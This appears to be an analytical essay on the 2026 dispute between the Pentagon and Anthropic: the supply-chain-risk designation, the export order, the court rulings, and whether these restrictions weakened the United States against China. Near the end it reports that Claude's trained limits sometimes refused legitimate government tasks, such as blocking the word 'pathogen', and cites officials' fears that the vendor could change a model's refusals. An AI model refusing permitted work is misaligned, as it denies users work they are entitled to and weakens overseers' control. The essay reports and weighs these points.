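# Does restricting a leading American AI company weaken the United States in its AI race with China?

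## What the United States restricted in 2026, and what competitiveness means

In 2026 the United States government restricted Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, in two ways. Starting in late February, it moved to shut the company out of military supply chains after Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its AI model without conditions. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models for 18 days. Critics said these measures helped China, the main US rival in AI. Defenders replied that a company whose products the military relies on must accept national-security terms.

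Officials announced a broader restriction than the law allowed, so the one that took effect was narrower than the one reported in the news. People who argue about American "competitiveness" in AI use the word for at least four different things, and a restriction can improve one while harming another. Most of the main speakers also have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic is a litigant, its rivals gain when it loses a contract, and the officials defending the exclusion imposed it.

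### Anthropic's work for the Pentagon

Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 with other former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that learns patterns from enormous datasets. Claude answers questions, writes text and software, and can carry out whole tasks on its own when it has access to tools.

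US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. On July 14, 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic was never the Pentagon's only choice. Its advantage was in classified work, where it says it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models.

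Claude Gov came with usage restrictions, the limits a company places on what customers may do with its models. By January 2026 these were looser than the restrictions for commercial customers, and they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets with no human decision. The Pentagon had accepted both prohibitions when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and again when it signed the 2025 contract.

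### The ultimatum and the designation

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses", which would let the military use Claude for anything the law permits, without further limits set by the company. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended that demand to all vendors in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

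Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law lags behind the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to defense, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. The Pentagon's reply concerned authority more than either use. In a statement quoted by O'Brien and Toropin (2026) in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability.

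On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive federal systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize defense orders. He proposed using the act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

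It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act extends that far. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities could support either side. What the government would need to demand depends on how Anthropic's limits worked. According to the district court, the two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov and could not see how the military used it, so an order to deliver the same model under different terms would require no engineering. But Anthropic also trains some limits into Claude itself. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Ordering Anthropic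 to retrain Claude would be a much larger demand than ordering it to sell the existing model.

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. A defender of the Pentagon might say the threats don't fully contradict each other, because a supplier's refusal is most dangerous to a military that cannot do without that supplier.

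That reply is more consistent with dependence than with a label meant for saboteurs. In the undisputed account of the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not say that the model was unsafe or could be compromised.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified military systems.

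The formal documents came the following week. On March 4 Anthropic received two letters, both dated March 3, each resting on a different statute. Quartz reported that no American company had received the designation before. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. After that the dispute moved mostly to the courts, with the export order arriving in the middle:

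- March 26: Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and one of the two designations.
- April 8: The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
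- June 12: The Commerce Department sent the export order, a letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals could use two Anthropic models.
- August 27: Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against its public criticism.
- September 25: The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term.
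- October 13: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

The August and September rulings point in opposite directions, but they concern different statutes, and both can stand at once.

### What the two statutes permit

Congress created the older power in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. It is now Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. The newer power, Section 4713 of the Code's title on public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The differences between them mattered a great deal to Anthropic.

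| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, and technology bought for them | Information technology generally, including cloud services and software |
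| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court challenge | Anthropic sued in a federal district court | Only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both powers deal with sabotage, malicious functions and other tampering with a system. Both require an official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and then to notify Congress. Until December 2024, section 3252 also required the secretary to have a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence assessment, that there was a "significant" risk. Congress replaced that requirement with a duty to consult procurement or other relevant officials, but the Pentagon's regulations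 still call for the assessment.

The most consequential difference is probably that Section 4713 refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary". An American company that openly disagrees with its customer is hard to describe as an adversary, but it is clearly a person. The judges disagreed about whether refusing a contract term amounts to a risk of tampering, which this wording does not settle.

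Neither statute supports what Hegseth announced on February 27. Both are procurement powers that let an official refuse to buy from a supplier and stop contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. They do not let an official forbid a company that builds aircraft for the Air Force from buying Claude for its accounting department. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* made this argument the same day. The argument was self-interested, but the Justice Department soon conceded the point. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department told Lin's court that the Section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. They could even use Claude, on a general licence, as a tool for writing software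 that goes into a military system. This reading was narrower than Anthropic's own. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, had assumed that the designation covered any use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract.

The president's order also went beyond Section 3252, which gives the defense secretary no authority over what civilian agencies buy. The 2018 act allows exclusion orders that cover more than one agency, but Wiley Rein found in the spring that the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

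The wider ban had effects even without legal force, because companies had to react before any court or government lawyer had narrowed it. Such an announcement can drive away at least a company's more cautious customers. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and look to other suppliers. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

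### Kinds of restriction, from mildest to most severe

"Restricting" a company covers anything from not renewing a contract to taking over the terms on which it sells. One way to rank the possibilities is by how far the government's control reaches beyond its own purchases:

1. Declining to buy. The government behaves like any dissatisfied customer. Hardly anyone disputes this power: Amodei called the choice of contractors the Pentagon's prerogative, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the Pentagon may pick its vendors.
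2. Excluding a company from military systems. The restriction now binds contractors too, though only in their work for the military. The two March designations belong here.
3. Barring contractors' unrelated dealings. Private companies must choose between the military and the supplier, even in business that never touches the government. Hegseth announced this on February 27.
4. Licensing exports. Foreign customers can buy only with the government's permission, as under the June export order.
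5. Compelling supply. The company loses the right to refuse a sale or to set its conditions. The Defense Production Act threat was of this kind.
6. Regulating the whole industry. Every frontier AI company comes under the same rules, whether or not it sells to the government. A law on military AI alone, of the sort Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write, would be a limited step in this direction.

The ranking is by reach, which may not match how much a measure hurts a company. A fully enforced ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic might well have hurt it more than a compelled sale, because large cloud companies that host Claude also sell to the military. In a compelled sale, the government would at least pay. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Industry-wide regulation comes last because it is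 the only measure on the list that affects all the American frontier companies at once, though light rules may cost each of them very little. When the government excludes one company, another American company can take the business, as OpenAI did within hours.

Of these measures, only the exclusion from military systems lasted. The export order ended after 18 days, the Justice Department disowned the ban on unrelated dealings within a month, and the government threatened to compel supply but never did. The events of 2026 are therefore a fair test of a mild restriction and a brief test of a harsher one, but weak evidence about how a long export ban or a true commercial boycott would affect the race with China.

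### Four meanings of competitiveness

Hegseth's January strategy opens with a line from an executive order by President Trump that makes it national policy to sustain American AI "dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. A policy can serve one of these aims without serving the others.

One meaning of competitiveness is having the best model. The usual measure is the capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Losing a military customer does not make a company's current model worse, but it could slow the next one if lost revenue leads the company to cut spending on chips and researchers. That damage would take time to appear and would be hard to separate from everything else that affects progress.

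Military use is a separate contest, because a country can have the best model and an army that barely uses it. The Department of War strategy treats military use as the race that counts. In it, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and asked for the newest models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release. He also demanded models free of usage restrictions. These demands conflict whenever the company with the best model insists on restrictions, and in February 2026 the Pentagon chose freedom from restrictions over access to one of the leading models. Whether that weakened the military depends on how good the substitutes were.

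Competitiveness can also mean share of world markets, that is, whether foreign companies and governments buy American or Chinese AI. Export controls affect this directly, but a Pentagon purchasing decision hardly does, unless foreign buyers take it as a sign of how Washington treats its companies. Market share can conflict with the other aims. Amodei said Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a step meant to protect the American lead.

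The last meaning is adoption, or how widely ordinary businesses, hospitals and public offices use AI. Which company leads matters much less here, because an insurer that switches from Claude to ChatGPT leaves American adoption unchanged. Restricting one company would lower adoption mainly if customers had no good substitute, or if they held back from using AI because they feared losing the next supplier too.

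The four are connected, because sales pay for training and the military can only use models that someone has built. But harm to one does not automatically harm the rest, and critics of the designation often claimed more than one harm at a time. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the decision would hurt both the American AI sector and the military's ability to get the best technology. One of these predictions could be right even if the other is wrong.

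The first week of March shows how much different measures of competitiveness can diverge. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Anthropic was losing defense contractors while gaining consumers, many of whom sympathized with its stand. Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up for Claude every day, and Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. The quality of the model had not changed since the week before, but the restriction was reducing its military use while its consumer use grew at home and abroad.

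The surge in sign-ups does not show that Anthropic gained more than it lost, because the figure comes from the company itself and a free account brings in much less than a corporate contract. The departures do not show that the military lost much, either. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI supplier.

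## The case that restricting a leading company helps China

If Lockheed Martin could change suppliers so easily, the case that the restrictions helped China has to rest on more than one lost contract. The people who made that case objected to the punishment and worried about what investors, other companies and foreign customers would conclude from it. Hardly any of them argued that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude.

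### Who made the argument

Much of this case came from Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI and was the main drafter of its AI Action Plan, so he was criticizing his own side but also defending a policy he had helped write. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, agreed with him. The foundation's *FAI Experts* (2026) collects what the two said around the February 27 deadline. A few days later, Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, made a related argument about foreign trust in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

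Thirty-five people sent an open letter on March 5 to the leaders of the two congressional committees that oversee the military, according to Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026). The signatories, listed with the full text in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), include former CIA director Michael Hayden, three former secretaries of the Navy or the Air Force, and several retired admirals and generals. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, heads of advocacy groups, a teachers' union president and the chief executive of a smaller AI company, Inflection AI, also signed.

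Hammond and Duffy also signed, as did the president of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Both organizations also published their own criticism. Treating each statement against the designation in early March as coming from different critics would therefore count several of the same people twice.

Four trade associations have the most obvious commercial interest. They supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on April 22 with TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Many of their members sell to the Pentagon and use Claude to build what they sell, so the exclusion directly costs them money. That gives the associations a motive to exaggerate, but they also know things about its practical effects that a think tank doesn't.

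Nearly all these people, apart from the associations, wrote before the Justice Department narrowed what Hegseth had announced. The open letter's signatories assumed that thousands of contractors and partners would have to cut all ties with Anthropic. So part of their case is about a boycott that never took legal effect. Ball knew by March 12 that the formal designation was narrower, but he still thought it harmful.

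### From lost customers to weaker models

Training a frontier model costs so much that companies rely on investors as well as sales to pay for the next one. Ball argues that the designation would take customers away from Anthropic, and that investors would then feel "huge skepticism about whether the company is worth funding". With less money, Anthropic could afford less computing power, so its next model would arrive later or be weaker. Since Anthropic is one of a handful of companies at the frontier, the American lead over China would shrink.

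R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* argues more generally that investors fund slow, expensive projects on the assumption that the government will honor contracts and won't expropriate assets. If they lose confidence in either, companies will spend money on political favor instead of research. According to Quartz's *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China*, state investment funds from Norway, Japan and the Middle East put money into San Francisco because they expect to get it out under predictable rules, while investors in Chinese AI have learned to allow for government crackdowns. If Washington punished companies for political reasons, that difference would narrow.

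The first link holds only if the lost customers account for a significant share of Claude's sales. Semafor reported in early March that Anthropic insisted the designation would have little impact on its business, but the company told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose billions. A company has reason to reassure its customers and to stress the harm in court, so neither statement is strong evidence of how much business Anthropic would lose.

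The argument also requires investors to act on their fears. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that Amodei spoke by phone with the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, while venture capital firms lobbied their contacts in the administration to prevent the designation. The investors clearly took it seriously, but they were trying to protect their investment and hadn't given up on it. Some blamed Amodei for antagonizing officials, which suggests that they thought he had caused the problem and didn't see it as a danger to American AI in general.

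A weaker Claude narrows the capability gap between the United States and China only if Claude is the best American model. If OpenAI or Google has a model just as good, the gap hardly changes.

Ball answers that early setbacks can grow. In a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon had kept Microsoft Windows out of its contractors' military work in the early 1990s. Microsoft might never have become the giant it is. The comparison is strongest if AI resembles operating systems, where each new customer makes the product more valuable to the next because developers write more software for it. But customers can probably change AI models more easily than they could abandon Windows.

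The trade associations gave reasons to think replacing Claude is harder than it looks, though. Their members use it to write code, test security and find vulnerabilities, and often can't tell afterwards which lines it helped to write. Many had found no viable substitute for some of these uses. In some cases a replacement would need at least six months of work to reach the same level of security. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, but by the associations' account it wanted contractors to start complying within days or weeks. This burdens American companies even if it scares off no investors. But the disruption is mostly one-time, so it matters less in a race that will last years.

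### Companies that avoid the Pentagon

The first of the open letter's three objections was that every technology company would learn that government contracts carry a risk of "existential retaliation" if it refuses a demand that conflicts with its own judgment about safety. The associations predicted that their members would "rationally recalculate" whether federal work is worth the risk. On February 26, before the deadline, the Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that the ultimatum could discourage private companies from cooperating with the military.

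Frightening AI companies probably hurts the United States more than China because the Pentagon relies more on companies that choose to work with it. Chinese companies have more to fear from their government than American ones do, but the Chinese army can presumably get their help whether they trust it or not. Ball described large Chinese technology companies as assets of the military. Three Georgetown researchers who had studied thousands of Chinese military procurement documents drew a similar lesson in *Foreign Affairs*, according to Hvylya's *Anthropic Dispute Sends a Dangerous Signal as China Races to Militarize AI*. They wanted stronger partnerships with AI companies and fewer public fights.

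But a frightened company can also give in. Nada Sanders, who studies supply chains, expected something like this in Northeastern Global News' *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*. She predicted that contract terms would become less negotiable and that companies might hesitate to build ethical safeguards that could lose them government business. If she is right, the military would get more compliant suppliers and, at least in the short run, lose no technology.

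In the first days, companies seemed to be giving in more than fleeing. OpenAI signed an agreement within hours, and R Street noted that xAI already had one and Google was close to deploying its models on classified systems. Duffy complained that Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Amazon and the rest of the defense industry had said almost nothing in public.

Duffy doubted that signing had given OpenAI much security. OpenAI said it had obtained prohibitions like Anthropic's and could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but Anthropic had also assumed it was free to leave.

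Fear would weaken the military only if it kept companies from working with it and those companies had something the others couldn't supply. Some of this would be very hard to observe, because companies don't announce bids they decide not to make. R Street conceded this, writing that the costs "will not appear on any ledger", but there is little basis for confidently predicting a harm that nobody could observe even if it happened.

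### Foreign buyers and researchers who might leave

When Ball worked in government, foreign officials sometimes told him that the United States was an unreliable partner because its policies changed every four years. He would reply that they should think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, which was far more stable. That reply works only while foreigners believe that American companies are separate from the American state. Duffy called the benefit of that belief a "trust premium" and thought Washington was wasting it. Whitford (2026) reported in *US designation against Anthropic could undermine global strategy* that by March 6 critics were also warning that the designation undercut the White House's own aim of exporting American AI technology. The trade associations said it would embolden China in its efforts to export government-backed AI.

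This would help China only if foreign customers saw a dispute over military contract terms as a warning about ordinary commercial service. They would also have to decide that OpenAI and Google were as risky as Anthropic, and that a Chinese supplier was less risky. That last judgment seems implausible if Ball is right about Chinese companies and China's army.

Open-weight models make this argument more plausible. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so users can run the models on their own machines and nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch them off. Duffy counted five major Chinese releases in about a month early in 2026, most of them easy to adapt and available worldwide.

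Chinese models are also much cheaper, which makes it hard to tell whether foreign buyers choose them because of the designation. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* cites Airbnb's chief executive, who said the company uses Chinese models because they cost less. Airbnb would presumably use them even if the Pentagon and Anthropic had no dispute. To blame the designation for a lost foreign sale, one would need a buyer who could afford the American model but rejected it for fear of American politics.

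The prediction that talent will leave is the least developed of the four. Ball came closest to making it when he said, soon after Hegseth's announcement, that he "could not possibly recommend starting an AI company in the United States" (quoted in Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*). He was talking about founders, and about a ban that would have forced Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia to give up their stakes in Anthropic.

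Researchers who left Anthropic would help China only if they went there or if their move weakened the American industry as a whole. A move to OpenAI would not affect the country's position. The dispute may even have made Anthropic more attractive to some researchers. Some of its investors told Reuters that if Amodei gave in, he might alienate employees who had joined because of his principles.

### A threat and an asset at once

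Ball and Hammond, like Amodei, criticized the February ultimatum as incoherent. Hammond said Claude could not be both so vital that the government had to seize it from its maker and so risky that the military had to ban it.

The military's dependence on Claude may explain the two threats, but it explains less of what the Pentagon did next. The trade associations pointed out that the Pentagon declared an urgent risk, then required Anthropic to keep supplying the service it considered risky for six more months. Citing press reports, they added that the Pentagon had expanded its use of Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, while the case was in court. The Pentagon could reply that it needed time to switch safely, which is a reasonable explanation for the six months but doesn't easily explain any expansion.

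For the race with China, the logic of the two threats probably matters less than the difficulty of planning around them. A company can prepare to lose a customer or to sell to one on terms it dislikes, but preparing for a government that may impose either outcome within the same week is much harder. Ball called forced supply "the quasi-nationalization of a frontier lab". Forced supply would probably have blurred the distinction between American and Chinese companies that he once promoted to foreign governments.

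Hammond also offered a calmer explanation, that Anthropic didn't trust the Pentagon always to use its technology appropriately and the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic to allow every use it needed. If he is right, officials valued Claude but distrusted the company that made it. Those views are consistent, so the contradiction lies in the remedies they chose.

### The comparison with DeepSeek

As of early March 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk but had not designated any Chinese AI company, including DeepSeek, whose R1 model set off a trillion-dollar fall in share prices in January 2025. Ball pointed this out, Duffy repeated it and credited him, and Axios made it a headline. Duffy concluded that for defense contractors, the regulatory risk of using American AI had just risen relative to that of using Chinese open-weight models.

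This is true of the label, but the label is a poor guide to how the government treated the two companies. A supply chain designation of DeepSeek would have added little, because Congress had already barred the company from the Pentagon. Section 1532 of the December 2025 defense law prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, the related company High Flyer or China generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use these tools either, though the defense secretary can grant waivers case by case.

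DeepSeek's lack of a designation is also very weak evidence of Washington's attitude toward the company, because almost no company receives one. By Duffy's own account, the Pentagon had never publicly used Section 3252 against any company before, and the 2018 act had produced only one public order, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

DeepSeek's position seems not to have changed since, although officials nearly changed it by another route. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported on June 17 that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*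 (2026) explains that the seven companies the department did add in November were all in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that the department was concerned about the diversion of advanced chips.

Other Chinese AI developers fared worse than DeepSeek. The Pentagon's June list of Chinese military companies has 188 entries, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the description, and Chinese companies feared that tougher sanctions might follow (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

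Part of the comparison is still sound. Hegseth's announced ban would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude even for its private accounts, and officials announced nothing similar for DeepSeek. In June, the administration both spared DeepSeek for the sake of relations with Beijing and cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Contractors learned about the Anthropic ban from a social media post on a Friday evening, whereas the DeepSeek ban was written in a statute. Duffy's point holds up fairly well if it is about surprise more than severity.

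### Whether rivals can absorb the loss

Most of the causal chains begin with harm to Anthropic and end with harm to the United States. But harm to one company harms the country only if other American companies can't take over its customers, staff and computing power, and in AI they can take over much of this. A bank that drops Claude can buy from OpenAI or Google, a researcher can move to another company in the same city, and another company would soon rent a data center that Anthropic gave up. Ball himself called AI a competitive market and said that Anthropic's position as the only supplier of a frontier model on classified systems was "not a fact of physics".

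Some of what a restricted company provides can't be transferred to its rivals. Cole McFaul of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research group, told Axios that the military risked losing the experience and efficiency it had built up with Claude. Competition may also suffer. In his conversation with Ball, Roberts counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leaders and worried that punishing one would hamper the rivalry that drives all of them. The other two would barely be affected if Anthropic shrank a little, but they would have one fewer serious competitor if it collapsed, so it matters a great deal whether critics had the narrow designation or the boycott in mind.

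The critics' main reply is that even if American rivals pick up the lost business, the precedent raises the risk for every American laboratory, including those rivals. An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter. If Anthropic loses $1 billion in yearly sales and American rivals pick up 90% of it, the industry is $100 million a year worse off. If American AI companies together raise $300 billion a year, and investors who watched the dispute want an extra 0.1 percentage points in return, that costs the companies $300 million a year. This is three times as much as the lost sales, and it would be almost impossible to find in any company's accounts. If investors want nothing extra, the industry loses only the $100 million.

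So the case depends heavily on whether investors and executives outside Anthropic thought the same thing could happen to them. There is some sign that they did. The Foundation for American Innovation listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who shared its concerns, even though he had reason as a competitor to welcome Anthropic's trouble. A group of founders, engineers and investors wrote in *An Open Letter to the Department of War and Congress* that the normal response to a failed negotiation is to part ways and work with a competitor. Ball thought that "great damage has been done" even if Hegseth later backed down, because everyone had seen what the government was willing to threaten.

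The worry revived in June after the export order, when Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) described government intervention as a risk that could hurt AI investors more than high valuations or heavy spending. The order was the second intervention, and it came from a different department for a different stated reason, which made it harder to dismiss the first as a clash of personalities. But both interventions were against Anthropic, so an investor in OpenAI could still treat the risk as specific to Anthropic.

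## The case that companies must accept national-security terms

Officials who defended the exclusion would agree that the risk was specific to Anthropic. In their account, the company lost the military's business because it refused a reasonable contract term, and a supplier that accepts the term doesn't face that risk. They argued that elected officials decide how the country uses force, and that a military can't depend on a tool its maker may limit or withdraw in wartime. They also thought that giving in to one supplier would encourage others to make demands, and that American AI could do without any single company.

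Fewer outsiders made this argument than the opposite one. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, from Joel Thayer, supported the Pentagon. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Most of the Pentagon's other defenders worked for the government and were justifying its own decision. But the Pentagon won the case, and some people with no part in the decision accepted at least the principle behind it.

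### Who decides how force is used

When Hegseth announced the ban on February 27, he accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He demanded "full, unrestricted access" to its models for every lawful purpose, according to the September ruling excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In April, after the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, acting attorney general Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness". He likewise said that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

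Minevich (2026), a business commentator, made the case most bluntly in Fortune, in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*: "No one elected Dario Amodei and we don't let Lockheed dictate targeting doctrine." He reported that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla admired Anthropic for having principles but disagreed with this one. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, which gained from the ban. Even Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), a blog post skeptical of Anthropic's faith in military AI, accepted that the Pentagon can reasonably demand products that meet its needs. The post noted that the Pentagon is not a normal customer because it regularly buys things that kill people.

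Nearly everyone agrees that officials should decide how to use force, but people disagree about whether Anthropic was trying to make that decision for them. Its two limits applied only to Claude, and the military could still build autonomous weapons with any other tool. This gave Anthropic much less power than a veto over operations would have. However, in early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems, so if an operation needed such a model, Anthropic's refusal could have had nearly the same effect as a veto until a replacement arrived.

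Minevich also argued that the limits were redundant because federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and Pentagon policy already restricts autonomous weapons. If so, the limits barely constrained the military, and the dispute was purely about authority. Amodei answered that surveillance law has gaps. The Pentagon can also change its policy on autonomous weapons whenever it likes, which it can't do with a supplier's contract.

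The democratic argument is strongest where lawmakers have set the limits. Thayer (2026) wrote in *In Claude We Trust?* that the federal government, "including Congress", should dictate the terms of war rather than any company. That reasoning supports a law on military AI at least as well as it supports a contract term that Hegseth wrote.

### A supplier that can change its product

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memorandum that gave most of the official reasons for the designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Weights are the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves.

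Michael also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis company, about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the executive's questions "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

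In court, Justice Department lawyer Eric Hamilton said he feared that Anthropic would manipulate its software if it objected to how the software was used, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lawfare reported that by July the government was arguing that undisclosed limits reflecting a company's private morality could endanger troops.

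The danger is more plausible in future versions of Claude than in the one already in use. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch, and the district court found that the company couldn't see how the military used Claude Gov. But each time Anthropic trains a new version, it can change what the model refuses to do, on purpose or by accident. The military could keep an old version, but that version would soon be obsolete. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas was willing to set aside the question of a kill switch but still thought the Pentagon had a concern because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

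Limits trained into a model can also block legitimate work by accident. The Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) calls these limits crude because they ignore context. In its example, Anthropic was worried about biological weapons and made Claude refuse to handle the word "pathogen". An army doctor tracing an outbreak would need that word. The example may not apply to the military's version, though. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* says Anthropic was already retraining Claude Gov to accept tasks that Claude normally refuses, such as handling classified information. Some refusals by a government model may therefore be defects that its maker is trying to fix.

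The Pentagon would have kept Claude if Anthropic had signed, which is a difficulty for its case. Anthropic would still have been training the same opaque model, with the same opportunities to change it. Signing would have helped somewhat, because Anthropic would then have broken its contract if it trained Claude to refuse a lawful use, but it would not have made Claude more predictable. Sharon Swingle, who argued the government's case in May, suggested that the main issue was trust. Axios quoted her warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from a company whose posture in the talks had become "increasingly hostile".

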